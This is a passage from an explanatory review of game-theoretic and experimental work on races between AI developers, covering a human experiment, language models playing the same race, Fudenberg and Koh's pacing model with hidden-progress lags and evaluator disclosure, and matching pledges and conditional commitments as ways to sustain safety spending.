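Fernández Domingos and Han turned the model into a game for pairs of strangers, with the round payoffs in the table above. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people, 44% of them South African.

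Each player acted as a company and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 0.2 probability of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end received 100 points, worth £2, and tied players received 50 each.

Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and that player then lost everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups. Throughout the race, players could see their own and their rival's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and position.

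If players can only be always safe or always unsafe, their expected payoffs determine which outcomes are stable. Two safe players expect 59 points each, which is half the prize plus 1 point in each of nine rounds. Two unsafe players expect 68(1 − r) each, where r is now the maximum risk. If one is safe and the other unsafe, the safe player expects 5.4 and the unsafe player 121.6(1 − r).

A safe player facing a safe rival therefore has no reason to switch if 59 ≥ 121.6(1 − r), which means the maximum risk r is at least 0.515. An unsafe player facing an unsafe rival has no reason to switch if 68(1 − r) ≥ 5.4, which means r is at most 0.921. Only unsafe play is stable below 0.515, only safe play is stable above 0.921, and both are stable in between. The groups with maximum risks of 60% and 90% were thus playing a coordination game.

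Players who can see each other's moves can also copy them, so Fernández Domingos and Han add the copier and an aggressive copier, which is unsafe in the first round and copies its rival from then on. With these strategies added, always-safe play is no longer stable at any of the three risk levels, because an aggressive copier facing an always-safe rival gains half a step in the first round, is safe for the rest of the race, and takes the whole prize with very little risk.

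An ordinary copier is harder to exploit, but an aggressive copier can still do it. The two take turns being unsafe, each copying the other's previous move, and the aggressive copier wins whenever the race has an odd number of rounds. It expects about 62 points if the maximum risk is 60% and about 47 if it is 90%, compared with 59 when both players are safe throughout. Ordinary copying is therefore stable only in the 90% group. In the other two groups, the stable strategies are always-unsafe play and aggressive copying, and pairs who follow them are unsafe in every round. Even when players can see each other's conduct perfectly, this game leads to safety only if winning by unsafe means is very dangerous.

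If players strongly imitate success, the evolutionary model predicts unsafe play of 99%, 98% and 2% as the maximum risk rises, according to figures in *Humans Are More Diverse*. People's behaviour shifted less sharply, with unsafe play after the first round at 64%, 56% and 56%. Fernández Domingos and Han could match this pattern only by assuming that players imitate success weakly and often try other strategies at random.

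The planned comparison of the 60% and 90% groups found no effect, and neither did the planned test of whether people who accept more risk in a gambling task are also less safe in the race. Players in the 10% group, which was added later, were significantly less safe than the others.

The evidence for reciprocity comes from analyses done after these tests failed. In the main analysis, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high when the rival's last move was unsafe as when it was safe. Players who opened with an unsafe move also tended to be less safe later.

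The estimated strength of the copying effect depends on the method. In the main analysis, players who had just been safe had 90% higher odds of making an unsafe choice after an unsafe move by their rival. A second analysis, of the type that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout the race. It finds odds only about a third higher, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore be a difference between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their estimates are associations and don't isolate the effect of one move on the next.

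They also report that players turn unsafe when they fall behind, but the weak effect described earlier applies only when both players had just been safe. After a round in which both were unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with players who were ahead a little more likely to be unsafe again. If the pattern is real, falling behind matters mainly because it can end a run of mutual safety.

### The race as played by language models

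*Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026) repeats the game with seven language models in place of people. Copies of the same model played each other, and the paper compares 60 players per model with the human results. It also measures how well five facts predict each player's next move: its own last move, its rival's last move, the gap between them, the maximum risk and the round number. The last column of the table shows how much of the prediction came from the rival's last move.

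| Players | Unsafe choices, first five rounds | Weight of the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | between 73% and 83% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but its choices depended little on what its rival had done. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for people, the rival's last move was by far the strongest predictor, although the other four facts ranked in a different order than they did for people. The figure for Claude Opus 5 is misleading because that model was unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, so a rival's last move just reflected the risk level that both players faced. The human figure also needs care,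 since the five facts together predicted people's moves only slightly better than chance.

Further races among three, four and five companies used GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. The market is again divided in proportion to speed, so a company's earnings depend on how many of its rivals are safe. GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 16% of its decisions with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. For GPT-5.4-nano the figures were 84%, 87% and 84%.

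Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of companies grew, but this is a poor test of Han and colleagues' prediction that larger groups are less safe. There were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and no matching two-company races. Adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 20% of its decisions when it was leading or tied for the lead and in 33% when it was last, which resembles the human tendency to take risks when behind. When the instructions described the company's executive as more willing to take risks, the model was instead unsafe more often when leading or tied than when last. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe more than 80% of the time in any position, except when the instructions described a cautious executive, in which case it was almost always safe.

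In the models tested for this, moving from the most cautious description to the most daring one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's risk tolerance, measured before the game, had almost no connection with how they played.

It's also unclear how well the models understood the game. When the researchers tested an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and gave the right expected payoff only 17% of the time. Its play also changed when neutral letters replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe", although the game was the same. The researchers therefore limit their conclusions to the models, instructions and settings they tested. Their results are relevant mainly to races in which AI agents make decisions, and add little to the human evidence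 about companies.

### From players to companies

A game can test whether a mechanism works under favourable conditions. In the human experiment, every player saw the rival's choices immediately and without error, and at the two higher risk levels two players who were always safe would have earned more than two who were always unsafe. Even so, more than half of all choices were unsafe. Visibility alone was not enough to produce safe conduct, at least when a lead of half a step won the whole prize.

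Researchers could measure how much visibility helped by hiding rivals' moves from half of the pairs and comparing the results. Fernández Domingos and Han list transparency, monitoring and commitment among the extensions they would like to see tested.

A player who copies a safe rival will also copy an unsafe one, so letting developers see each other's safety spending would encourage safety only if they were already spending a fair amount. A company that learned its rivals spent almost nothing on safety might cut its own spending.

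Some features of the game probably made players act less safely than companies would. Two unsafe players earn 2 points each per round and two safe ones earn 1 each, so the only reason for caution is that the winner risks losing its own earnings. A setback never hurts the loser. If a disaster threatened everyone, a developer would benefit directly from its rival's caution and might have more reason to encourage it. The players were also strangers who played together once, for nine rounds on average, and could not talk to each other or make promises. Company leaders have reputations to protect and can negotiate, although competition law limits what they may agree to.

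Other features of the game probably made safety easier than it would be in practice. A company must infer its rival's safety spending from published reports and rumours, and may take months to notice a cut. That spending can lie anywhere between lavish and negligible, so the company has no clear signal to copy. The prize in the game was £2, whereas a company that believes it is close to an AI that could dominate the industry faces a far stronger temptation to cut safety. In Han and colleagues' model, copying fails in that situation.

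## The case that the threat of racing can hold both developers back

In Han and colleagues' race, copying a rival fails near the finish because a lead of half a step wins everything. The race in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has no finish line. Its two firms earn profits until a disaster happens, and a lead raises a firm's profits without ending the contest, so each firm always has future profits to lose. Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that rivals who share an interest in avoiding a bad outcome may restrain themselves. Fudenberg and Koh ask when firms that care only about profit would do so without a government forcing them to. They find that the prospect of a race can keep both firms from starting one, provided that each would soon see the other speeding up.

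### Speed, safety and profit

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and development has no direct cost. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. The safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. In the model, pacing means staying on the threshold by moving at speed g.

The danger depends only on the more capable firm, and there is none until that firm passes the threshold. Both firms then face a hazard rate, which may jump at the threshold and may keep rising as that firm moves further past it. A pause does not remove the hazard, because the systems already built are still ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

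If firm 1 has capability A_1 and firm 2 has A_2, firm 1 earns profit at the rate

exp(αA_1 − βA_2).

Each firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Each firm discounts future profit at rate r.

Let α be 2, β be 1, r be 3 and g be 0.5, which are values that Fudenberg and Koh use in one of their own illustrations. Let the hazard be the same number, λ, everywhere above the threshold. A payoff below means a firm's expected future profit, discounted to the present and divided by its current rate of profit. If the two firms start level on the threshold and pace forever, their profits grow at g(α − β), or 0.5, and each gets

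1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4.

If they race forever, their profits grow faster, at α − β, or 1, but a disaster may end them at any time. Each then gets

1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(2 + λ).

When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth the same.

### Three ranges of danger

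Fudenberg and Koh compare a racing strategy, in which a firm always moves at full speed, with a pacing strategy. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up. A leader slows or pauses to let its rival draw level, although it may first race a little further. Two level firms pace if they are on the threshold and pause if they are slightly above it.

In the table, a strategy is stable if neither firm could gain by abandoning it from any position while the other firm follows it.

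| Effective hazard | In the example | Racing strategy | Pacing strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Stable | Not stable |
| Between the two boundaries | 0.5 to 1 | Stable | Stable |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Not stable | Stable |

Both boundaries depend on how much profit growth a firm loses by slowing down. A firm that moves at speed g instead of 1 gives up 1 − g units of capability per unit of time. If its rival slows down as well, the firm loses (1 − g)(α − β) in profit growth, because the rival's slower progress makes up for part of the loss. This loss is 0.5 in the example, so joint pacing is worthwhile when it removes a hazard above 0.5. A firm that slows down alone loses the full (1 − g)α, which is 1 in the example. The boundaries therefore differ by (1 − g)β, the harm done by the rival's extra progress when it does not slow down.

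Below the lower boundary, no threat can sustain pacing. A firm that races from the threshold can never fall behind and faces the same danger as in a joint race, so it is guaranteed at least the joint-racing payoff whatever its rival does. At a hazard of 0.3, that payoff is 0.43, more than the 0.4 from pacing. Neither firm regrets the race, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma, but other people might well regret it. Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as lost profit and note that firms that cared about any of the wider harm would race in fewer cases.

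Between the boundaries, the firms are in a coordination game. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, the leader is on the threshold, its rival is 0.1 behind, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Racing immediately gives the leader a payoff of 0.345. If the leader paces until its rival catches up and the rival then races on, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety and gets 0.340. If the rival instead paces once it has caught up, the paper's formulas give the leader 0.370. Slowing down is therefore worth trying if the leader thinks its rival is more than about 17% likely to reciprocate. The leader risks little because it can resume racing as soon as its rival passes the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh examine this kind of trust more fully in *Racing to Ruin*.

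Above the upper boundary, a leader on the threshold gains by pacing for a while even if its rival will never slow down, since the leader alone determines the danger until the rival catches up. The racing strategy is then no longer stable. Firms may still race, however. If two firms are level and each is sure that the other will race, neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone, because the rival's capability sets the hazard. In the hidden-progress version of the model, Fudenberg and Koh show that a joint race from a level start remains an equilibrium in this weaker sense at any hazard.

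The pacing strategy doesn't always lead to pacing either. Level firms that are far above the threshold keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would slow their growth and leave them exposed to the hazard. At a hazard of 0.8, the formulas imply that they pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.1 units of time. In this model, firms that discuss restraint only once their systems are far ahead of safety research will keep racing, although they would have held back earlier.

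Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing. With a constant hazard, raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 halves both boundaries, to 0.25 and 0.5. But when the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance from the threshold, even safety research that almost keeps up with full-speed development does not rule out a race, because the distance then grows so slowly that the danger takes a long time to build.

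Fiercer competition can also make pacing easier to sustain. If β rises towards α while the hazard stays constant, the lower boundary falls towards zero, because firms that profit mainly at each other's expense gain little when both race. The upper boundary does not move, so racing remains stable over the same range.

### Why the threat is believable

The pacing strategy depends only on the firms' current positions. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can remember each other's past actions and play grim trigger, in which any departure from the agreed path leads to a permanent race. If the hazard never exceeds the upper boundary, grim trigger sustains permanent pacing exactly when each firm does at least as well from joint pacing as from joint racing. The result also holds for other profit formulas, as long as a firm's own progress always raises its profit by at least some minimum proportion.

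This condition is easier to meet than the one in the earlier two-developer example, where a cheat gained at least one period before its rival could react. Here the rival sees a departure and speeds up immediately, so the cheat gains no lead and ends up in a joint race. When everything is visible, profit-seeking firms that all prefer pacing to racing can therefore sustain pacing, though they may still race if each expects the others to.

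The threat is believable only if a firm would want to race once its rival had started. Falling behind by one unit of capability reduces the logarithm of a firm's profit by α. In the time it takes to lose that unit, the firm avoids at most λ/(1 − g) units of cumulative hazard. At any hazard below the upper boundary, the hazard avoided is smaller than α, so racing is the firm's best response and the threat needs no promise to back it up.

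The same threat can sustain arrangements that are riskier than pacing. If the firms are patient enough (which requires r + λ to be less than α, unlike in the example), they can take turns, one racing while the other waits. Each then earns more than it would from pacing, but the leading firm spends time above the threshold, which creates real danger. Cooperation between developers therefore makes the public safer only when the arrangement that suits them is also safe.

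A disaster would ruin both firms, which still limits the danger, because a firm that pauses can count on its rival to avoid the worst risks. Fudenberg and Koh use this to put an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date. The limit holds in every equilibrium, provided that safety progresses faster than half of full speed and r is greater than α.

### When the best models are hidden

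The argument so far assumes that each firm sees the other's capability at every moment. But developers use new models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. The paper's example is Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its public announcement.

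Fudenberg and Koh assume that a model becomes public, and starts to generate profit and danger, only after a fixed lag L. A firm can therefore cheat unseen for a while. If both firms have agreed to pace at speed g and one speeds up to the maximum of 1, it gains 1 − g on its rival per unit of time and builds a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival can respond. The rival then races too, but it cannot exceed full speed, so the firm that cheated keeps its lead permanently.

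B(L) is the payoff from cheating in this way. It has two parts, one for the period in which the rival is still pacing and one for the race that follows. The second part includes the factor exp(β(1 − g)L), which is the extra profit from the permanent lead. With a constant hazard and the example's values, the formula simplifies to

B(L) = (1 − w)/(1.5 + λ) + w/(2 + λ), where w = exp(−(1.5 + λ)L).

This is a weighted average of the payoff from cheating if the rival never responded, 1/(1.5 + λ), and the payoff from a joint race, 1/(2 + λ). When there is no lag, w is 1 and the payoff from cheating is no higher than from a joint race. As the lag grows, w shrinks and cheating becomes more attractive.

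Pacing lasts if B(L) is no greater than the pacing payoff, 0.4. The longest tolerable lag, L*, is the one at which they are equal:

L* = −ln(0.8(1 − λ)(2 + λ))/(1.5 + λ).

The last column of the table gives the cheat's profit at the end of a lag of L*, compared with what it would have earned by pacing.

| Hazard λ | Payoff from joint racing | Longest tolerable lag L* | Lead built by then | Cheat's extra profit by then |
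|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 9% |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 42% |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 84% |

An agreement can hold despite more secrecy when the technology is more dangerous, because cheating starts a race and a higher hazard makes that race worth less to the cheat. Suppose the observation lag is 0.35. At a hazard of 0.9, a firm gets 0.386 from cheating, so pacing holds. At a hazard of 0.6, it gets 0.432 from cheating, so pacing fails, although both firms would get more from pacing than the 0.385 they get from racing. The lag creates a prisoner's dilemma that does not exist when everything is visible.

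Faster detection helps only when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms would rather race together than hold back together, so even instant detection would not restrain them. At 1 or more, a firm would not gain from cheating even if its rival never noticed, so any lag is tolerable. For both firms to hold back, a lag of 0.35 requires a hazard of at least 0.8, a lag of 0.175 requires about 0.68, and no lag requires 0.5. Estimating what transparency would achieve therefore requires some idea of how dangerous the firms believe the race to be.

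The lags in the table are measured in the model's unit of time, which is how long a firm at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability. Nobody has matched this unit to the calendar. If it were a year, a lag of 0.35 would be about four months. But a hazard of 0.8 would then mean a 55% chance of disaster within a year of passing the threshold, and a firm with r at 3 would value a dollar of profit due in a year at 5 cents. If it were a decade, the lag would be three and a half years, the hazard would be about 8% a year, and the dollar would be worth 74 cents. At a hazard of 0.6, six weeks of secrecy, as with Mythos Preview, would be slightly too long if the unit were a year and harmless if it were a decade. The example shows how the tolerable lag varies with danger, but not whether today's secrecy is too long.

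In analyzing the lag, Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a hidden model is harmless until it is released. Maheshwari and colleagues point out that internal use also creates risks. If the danger began as soon as a firm built a model, cheating would be somewhat less attractive than B(L) implies, since the cheating firm would run the risk before earning anything from the model. Its rival, however, would face a danger it could not see.

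Tan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about danger in a preemption game, in which each player wants to act before the other. When both players bear the cost of a catastrophe, the risk cancels out of each player's decision whether to deploy, and a worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which they deploy at an expected loss. The risk cancels out in a similar way in Fudenberg and Koh's model when evenly matched firms each expect the other to race, because holding back alone would not reduce the danger. Danger restrains their firms only if one firm's caution changes what the other does, or if a leader can reduce the danger by itself. Whether real developers are closer to Tan's players or to Fudenberg and Koh's firms depends largely on whether they can respond to each other's moves before a lead becomes decisive.

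### Would disclosure to evaluators shorten the lag?

Fudenberg and Koh infer that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before release. They suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside organization that tracks research from inside the company, could shorten or remove the lag before a rival learns of cheating. Their example is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. The inference is sound within the model, but an evaluator may learn of cheating long before the rival does.

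In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likewise gives information about compute and training as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. Such information is among what a rival would most want for judging how fast Anthropic was moving.

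A rival in the model, though, needs to know only whether the other firm has left the agreed path, and an evaluator could publish that verdict without this evidence. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But the verdict would also have to be reliable, and METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain. Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out false alarms because its firms never misread each other.

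The evaluator's verdict also has to come quickly. METR published its assessment of October's conditions on 5 November, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published later that month, allows the company to request publication delays. If companies keep a model internal for only a few weeks, a report that also takes a few weeks shortens the lag very little. An evaluator would help much more if the model stayed hidden for many months, or if the evaluator had a duty to raise an alarm at once.

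Disclosure by one firm would not be enough. Each firm's temptation to cheat depends on how long its own conduct stays hidden, so a firm that opens itself to evaluators reduces only its own temptation. If the lag is 0.35 and the hazard is 0.6, and only one firm discloses, the other still gains by cheating and pacing fails. A firm therefore has good reason to make its openness conditional on its rival's.

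Disclosure could also do harm in ways that the model leaves out. It could encourage close rivals to cut corners, as in the highly decisive races of Emery-Xu and colleagues, although the states in that model cannot use the information to enforce restraint. Anthropic's concern is that the details would help competitors go faster. But the calculations in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* suggest that if every lab published its capability findings at once, the labs would slow to the pace they would have chosen together, because no lab could get ahead and each would bear all the danger that its own research added. Actual publication is partial and late, and it also reaches foreign rivals, so it might speed competitors up without removing anyone's reason to race.

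### Two identical firms and a threshold that rises by itself

Fudenberg and Koh's firms have the same profit formula, patience and view of the danger. AI developers disagree about the danger, and this alone could defeat the threat, which works only if every firm prefers pacing to a joint race. Suppose one firm puts the hazard at 0.8 and the other at 0.4. The second firm values a joint race at 0.417, which is more than it expects from pacing, so the prospect of its rival racing does not deter it. Once it speeds up, the more worried firm's best response is to race as well.

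Fudenberg and Koh's model also has only two firms. With more, any one of them could cheat, and each would have to watch all the others. A third firm halved the tolerable lag in the earlier calculation based on cartels, and a similar effect seems likely here, though Fudenberg and Koh don't derive one. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each lab's incentive to race grows with the number of labs, so restraint is probably harder to sustain with more of them. In that paper's calibrated example, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every scientific field, and a common limit on research would stretch this to 69 months. If one lab adopts the common pace alone, the others slow only part of the way. But no lab in that model can threaten to speed up later, so the result shows the effect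 of one-sided restraint without the threat that Fudenberg and Koh add.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threshold rises at rate g whatever the firms do, so a firm that can see its rival's capability knows all it needs to know about its rival's conduct. If g depended on the firms' own safety spending, a firm could cut that spending while keeping to the agreed speed. The threshold would then rise more slowly for both firms, and a rival that watched only capability would not detect the cut. If such cuts lowered g from 0.5 to 0.4, the smallest hazard at which the threat of racing could sustain pacing would rise from 0.5 to 0.6, even with no lag.

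## The case for pledges that bind only if the rival complies

The threat of racing can hold down a rival's speed, but it does little to stop the rival from quietly cutting its safety spending. Developers could instead make promises about safety spending, but an unconditional promise can leave a developer worse off if its rival doesn't match it. In the earlier two-developer example, a developer that keeps a promise to spend 2 while its rival goes on spending 0.5 gets −0.25, instead of the 0.875 it would get if both raced. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) makes the general point that no one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

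A conditional commitment limits a developer's loss. If the developer has to spend 2 only when its rival is bound to do the same, it can do no worse than 0.875, as long as the condition works as written. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea to Schelling, who argued in 1956 that a bargainer can gain by committing irreversibly to a conditional choice.

### Matching a rival's safety spending

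The simplest conditional commitment is a matching pledge, in which a developer promises to add a fixed amount of safety spending for every unit its rival offers. Economists developed the idea for public goods, which benefit people whether or not they paid for them. *Understanding Collective Action* (Guttman 1978) predicts that identical, fully informed actors who can match one another's contributions will voluntarily fund the efficient amount of a public good.

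The model in Guttman's *A Non-Cournot Model of Voluntary Collective Action* (1982) has two stages. Each actor first announces a matching rate, then chooses an unconditional contribution, knowing all the rates. If others add r units for each unit an actor gives, that actor has to give only 1/(1 + r) units for each unit of the public good.

Safety spending in the two-developer example is a public good with a competitive penalty attached. Let each developer choose an offer, a, and spend its own offer plus m times the other's, so that developer 1 spends x_1 = a_1 + m·a_2. If developer 1 raises its offer by one unit, its own spending rises by 1 and its rival's by m. The additional safety is worth b(1 + m) to developer 1. The extra unit costs it x_1 directly, and it loses g(1 − m) in competitive position, since its rival slows down as well. Developer 1 therefore raises its offer until its spending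 reaches

b(1 + m) − g(1 − m).

With b at 1 and g at 0.5, this is 0.5 without matching and 2 with full matching, which is the jointly best level.

| Matching rate m | Each developer spends | Payoff to each | Payoff from secretly spending 0.5 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 1.37 | 1.44 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.72 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.625 | 1.93 | 2.56 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3.125 |

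Matching counters both reasons developers spend too little on safety. A developer that ignores how its safety spending benefits its rival still gets extra safety from the rival in return, and one that fears falling behind knows its rival will slow down too. Under full matching, safety spending carries no competitive penalty because neither developer can spend less than the other.

Developers also have a reason to choose high matching rates. Developer 1's spending depends on developer 2's matching rate, not on its own. If developer 1 raises its rate, developer 2 offers more, and developer 1 can reduce its own offer to keep its total spending the same. Suppose both match at 0.5 and developer 1 alone raises its rate to 0.6. It still spends 1.25, but developer 2's spending rises to 1.4 and developer 1's payoff rises from 1.72 to 1.94. Developer 2 has the same incentive, and neither gains from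 raising its rate further once both match in full.

One-sided matching is much less attractive for the developer whose spending is matched. Suppose developer 1 matches at a rate of 0.4 and developer 2 does not match at all. Developer 2 raises its spending to 1.1 in response to the discount, but developer 1 cuts its own offer almost to nothing and spends only 0.5 in total. Developer 1's payoff rises to 1.78, while developer 2's falls to 0.70, below the 0.875 it gets from racing. *Pareto Improvement through Unilateral Matching of Public Good Contributions* (2014) describes the same paradox for public goods in general and shows that a commitment device can remove it. In the example, developer 1 only has to promise not to cut its offer below 0.5. Its payoff is then 1.68 and developer 2's is 1.36, both higher than from racing.

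Guttman's prediction depends on assumptions that real developers may not meet. His actors are identical, and their matching rates fall if paying for the public good makes them feel poorer and so less willing to buy more of it. Guttman's *Matching behavior and collective action. Some experimental evidence* did find some support among people, whose contributions rose and fell together, whereas the standard theory predicts that people give less when others give more. This suggests that people reciprocate, but the contributors had no competitor trying to overtake them.

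The derivation also assumes that each developer spends what it has pledged. If nobody can see the matched spending, a developer can announce an offer, accept its rival's match and keep spending 0.5. Under full matching, its payoff would be 3.125 instead of 2, the same gain from cheating as in the original prisoner's dilemma. Matching makes a developer willing to offer more, but someone still has to check that the spending happens, for example by inspecting the matched safety research.

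### Contracts that refer to each other

Under matching pledges, each developer's safety spending varies with its rival's. Two developers could instead sign an if-then contract, in which each promises a fixed level of safety spending if the other makes the same promise. Such a contract raises a logical problem as well as practical ones, because each promise depends on the other.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows how conditional pledges can go wrong. Suppose two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, since each would have to be $50 below the other. Two developers that each promised to spend a little more on safety than the other would have the same problem. If they promised only to copy each other's conduct, both being careful and both being reckless would fit their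 promises.

Kalai and colleagues avoid the circle by making each pledge depend on the other pledge rather than on the resulting conduct. In their example, a divorcing couple can each hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer but is aggressive toward a tough one. Each lawyer needs to know only the other's type, so neither has to predict what the other will do.

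A developer's pledge might read, "We will spend 2 on safety if our rival has signed this same pledge, and 0.5 if it has not." The table gives a developer's payoff from signing this pledge, from promising to spend 2 regardless, and from simply racing.

| Developer's choice | Rival signs the conditional pledge | Rival promises 2 regardless | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the conditional pledge | 2 | 3.125 | 0.875 |
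| Promise 2 regardless | −0.25 | 2 | −0.25 |
| Race | 0.875 | 3.125 | 0.875 |

Signing a self-executing conditional pledge is never worse than racing, and it is better if the rival signs too. Any chance that the rival will sign is therefore reason enough for a developer to sign. In the repeated game, a developer had to be very confident in its rival when breaches took a long time to detect.

The commitment folk theorem generalizes the example. For any game with two players and finitely many options, Kalai and colleagues construct a set of commitment devices that lets the players reach, in equilibrium, every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each at least what it could guarantee itself. Commitment is voluntary, and if a player declines, its rival's device cannot respond to the action that player then chooses. Unlike other models of cooperation, the theorem does not rely on repeated play.

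The theorem allows bad bargains as well as good ones. The two developers could sign a contract that requires developer 2 always to spend 2 but excuses developer 1 half the time, with a joint lottery deciding when. Developer 1 would then expect 2.56 and developer 2 would expect 0.875, exactly what it gets from racing. Signing this contract is also an equilibrium, and so is refusing to sign anything. Kalai and colleagues compare the choice to a property office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. People usually agree on a contract by talking first. Developers could do the same, but they might argue for a long time over who should give up more.

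A larger gap between the theorem and real pledges is that a device in the model always does what it is built to do, and the other player's device can always identify it. A company can make its pledge identifiable by publishing the text, but publishing it doesn't make the company spend any money. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their devices are mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life. They also report that economists disagree over whether a commitment that the other side cannot observe changes anything.

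Computer programs come closer to the ideal of a conditional pledge because one program can read another's code before acting. A program might cooperate with an exact copy of itself and defect against everything else. Such a program would, however, reject a rival whose code made the same promise but was written differently. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* also warns that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical.

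### Disclosing only to a rival that reciprocates

A developer may also decline an agreement because proving its compliance would reveal other private information. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) adds private information to the theory of commitments and lets each player choose what to reveal based on the other's commitment.

Parties that can prove a fact about themselves usually disclose it. If careful developers can prove that they are careful, rivals will assume the worst of those who stay silent, so all but the least careful have a reason to disclose. But this argument can fail when the proof reveals more than the fact in question.

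DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with two countries on the verge of war over a territory. Country 1 offers to divide it but does not know whether country 2's army is strong. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point, and country 1 could then attack there. Without that information, country 1 would not risk a sneak attack, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. A strong country 2 may therefore keep the inspectors out, and if country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, the two go to war even though both would have preferred a settlement.

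Conditional disclosure removes the dilemma because country 2 can admit the inspectors only if country 1 has committed to a fair division and to not attacking the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such commitments. It shows that players can reach any feasible outcome in which each player's expected payoff, given its private information, is at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it. These outcomes include all the efficient ones, some of which players cannot reach if they can only disclose unconditionally or not at all.

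AI developers face a similar problem. A company that proved how much computing power it uses for safety might also reveal to a rival how much it uses to train new models, and therefore how fast it is moving. Under conditional disclosure, it would share this information only with a rival that had committed to sharing its own and to not using what it learned. The commitment not to use the information is the hardest to arrange, because engineers who have seen a competitor's plans cannot forget them. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their results as an upper limit on what very transparent agents could achieve and say that current systems lack such abilities.

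### Pledges backed by penalties

When a pledge cannot be enforced automatically, a penalty for breaking it may make it worth keeping. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) adds sanctions to the earlier model, in which developers race over several rounds for a prize that is close. In that model, safety was better for both developers when the risk of disaster, r, exceeded 0.33, but it spread on its own only when r exceeded 0.78.

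Before racing, two developers can agree to work safely. The agreement stands only if both accept it. A developer that agrees and then works unsafely faces a sanction that slows it down, while one that openly declines does not. Han and colleagues compare five strategies:

- sign, keep the agreement and punish a partner that breaks it;
- sign and keep the agreement, but leave the punishing to others;
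- sign and cheat;
- decline and work safely anyway;
- decline and work unsafely.

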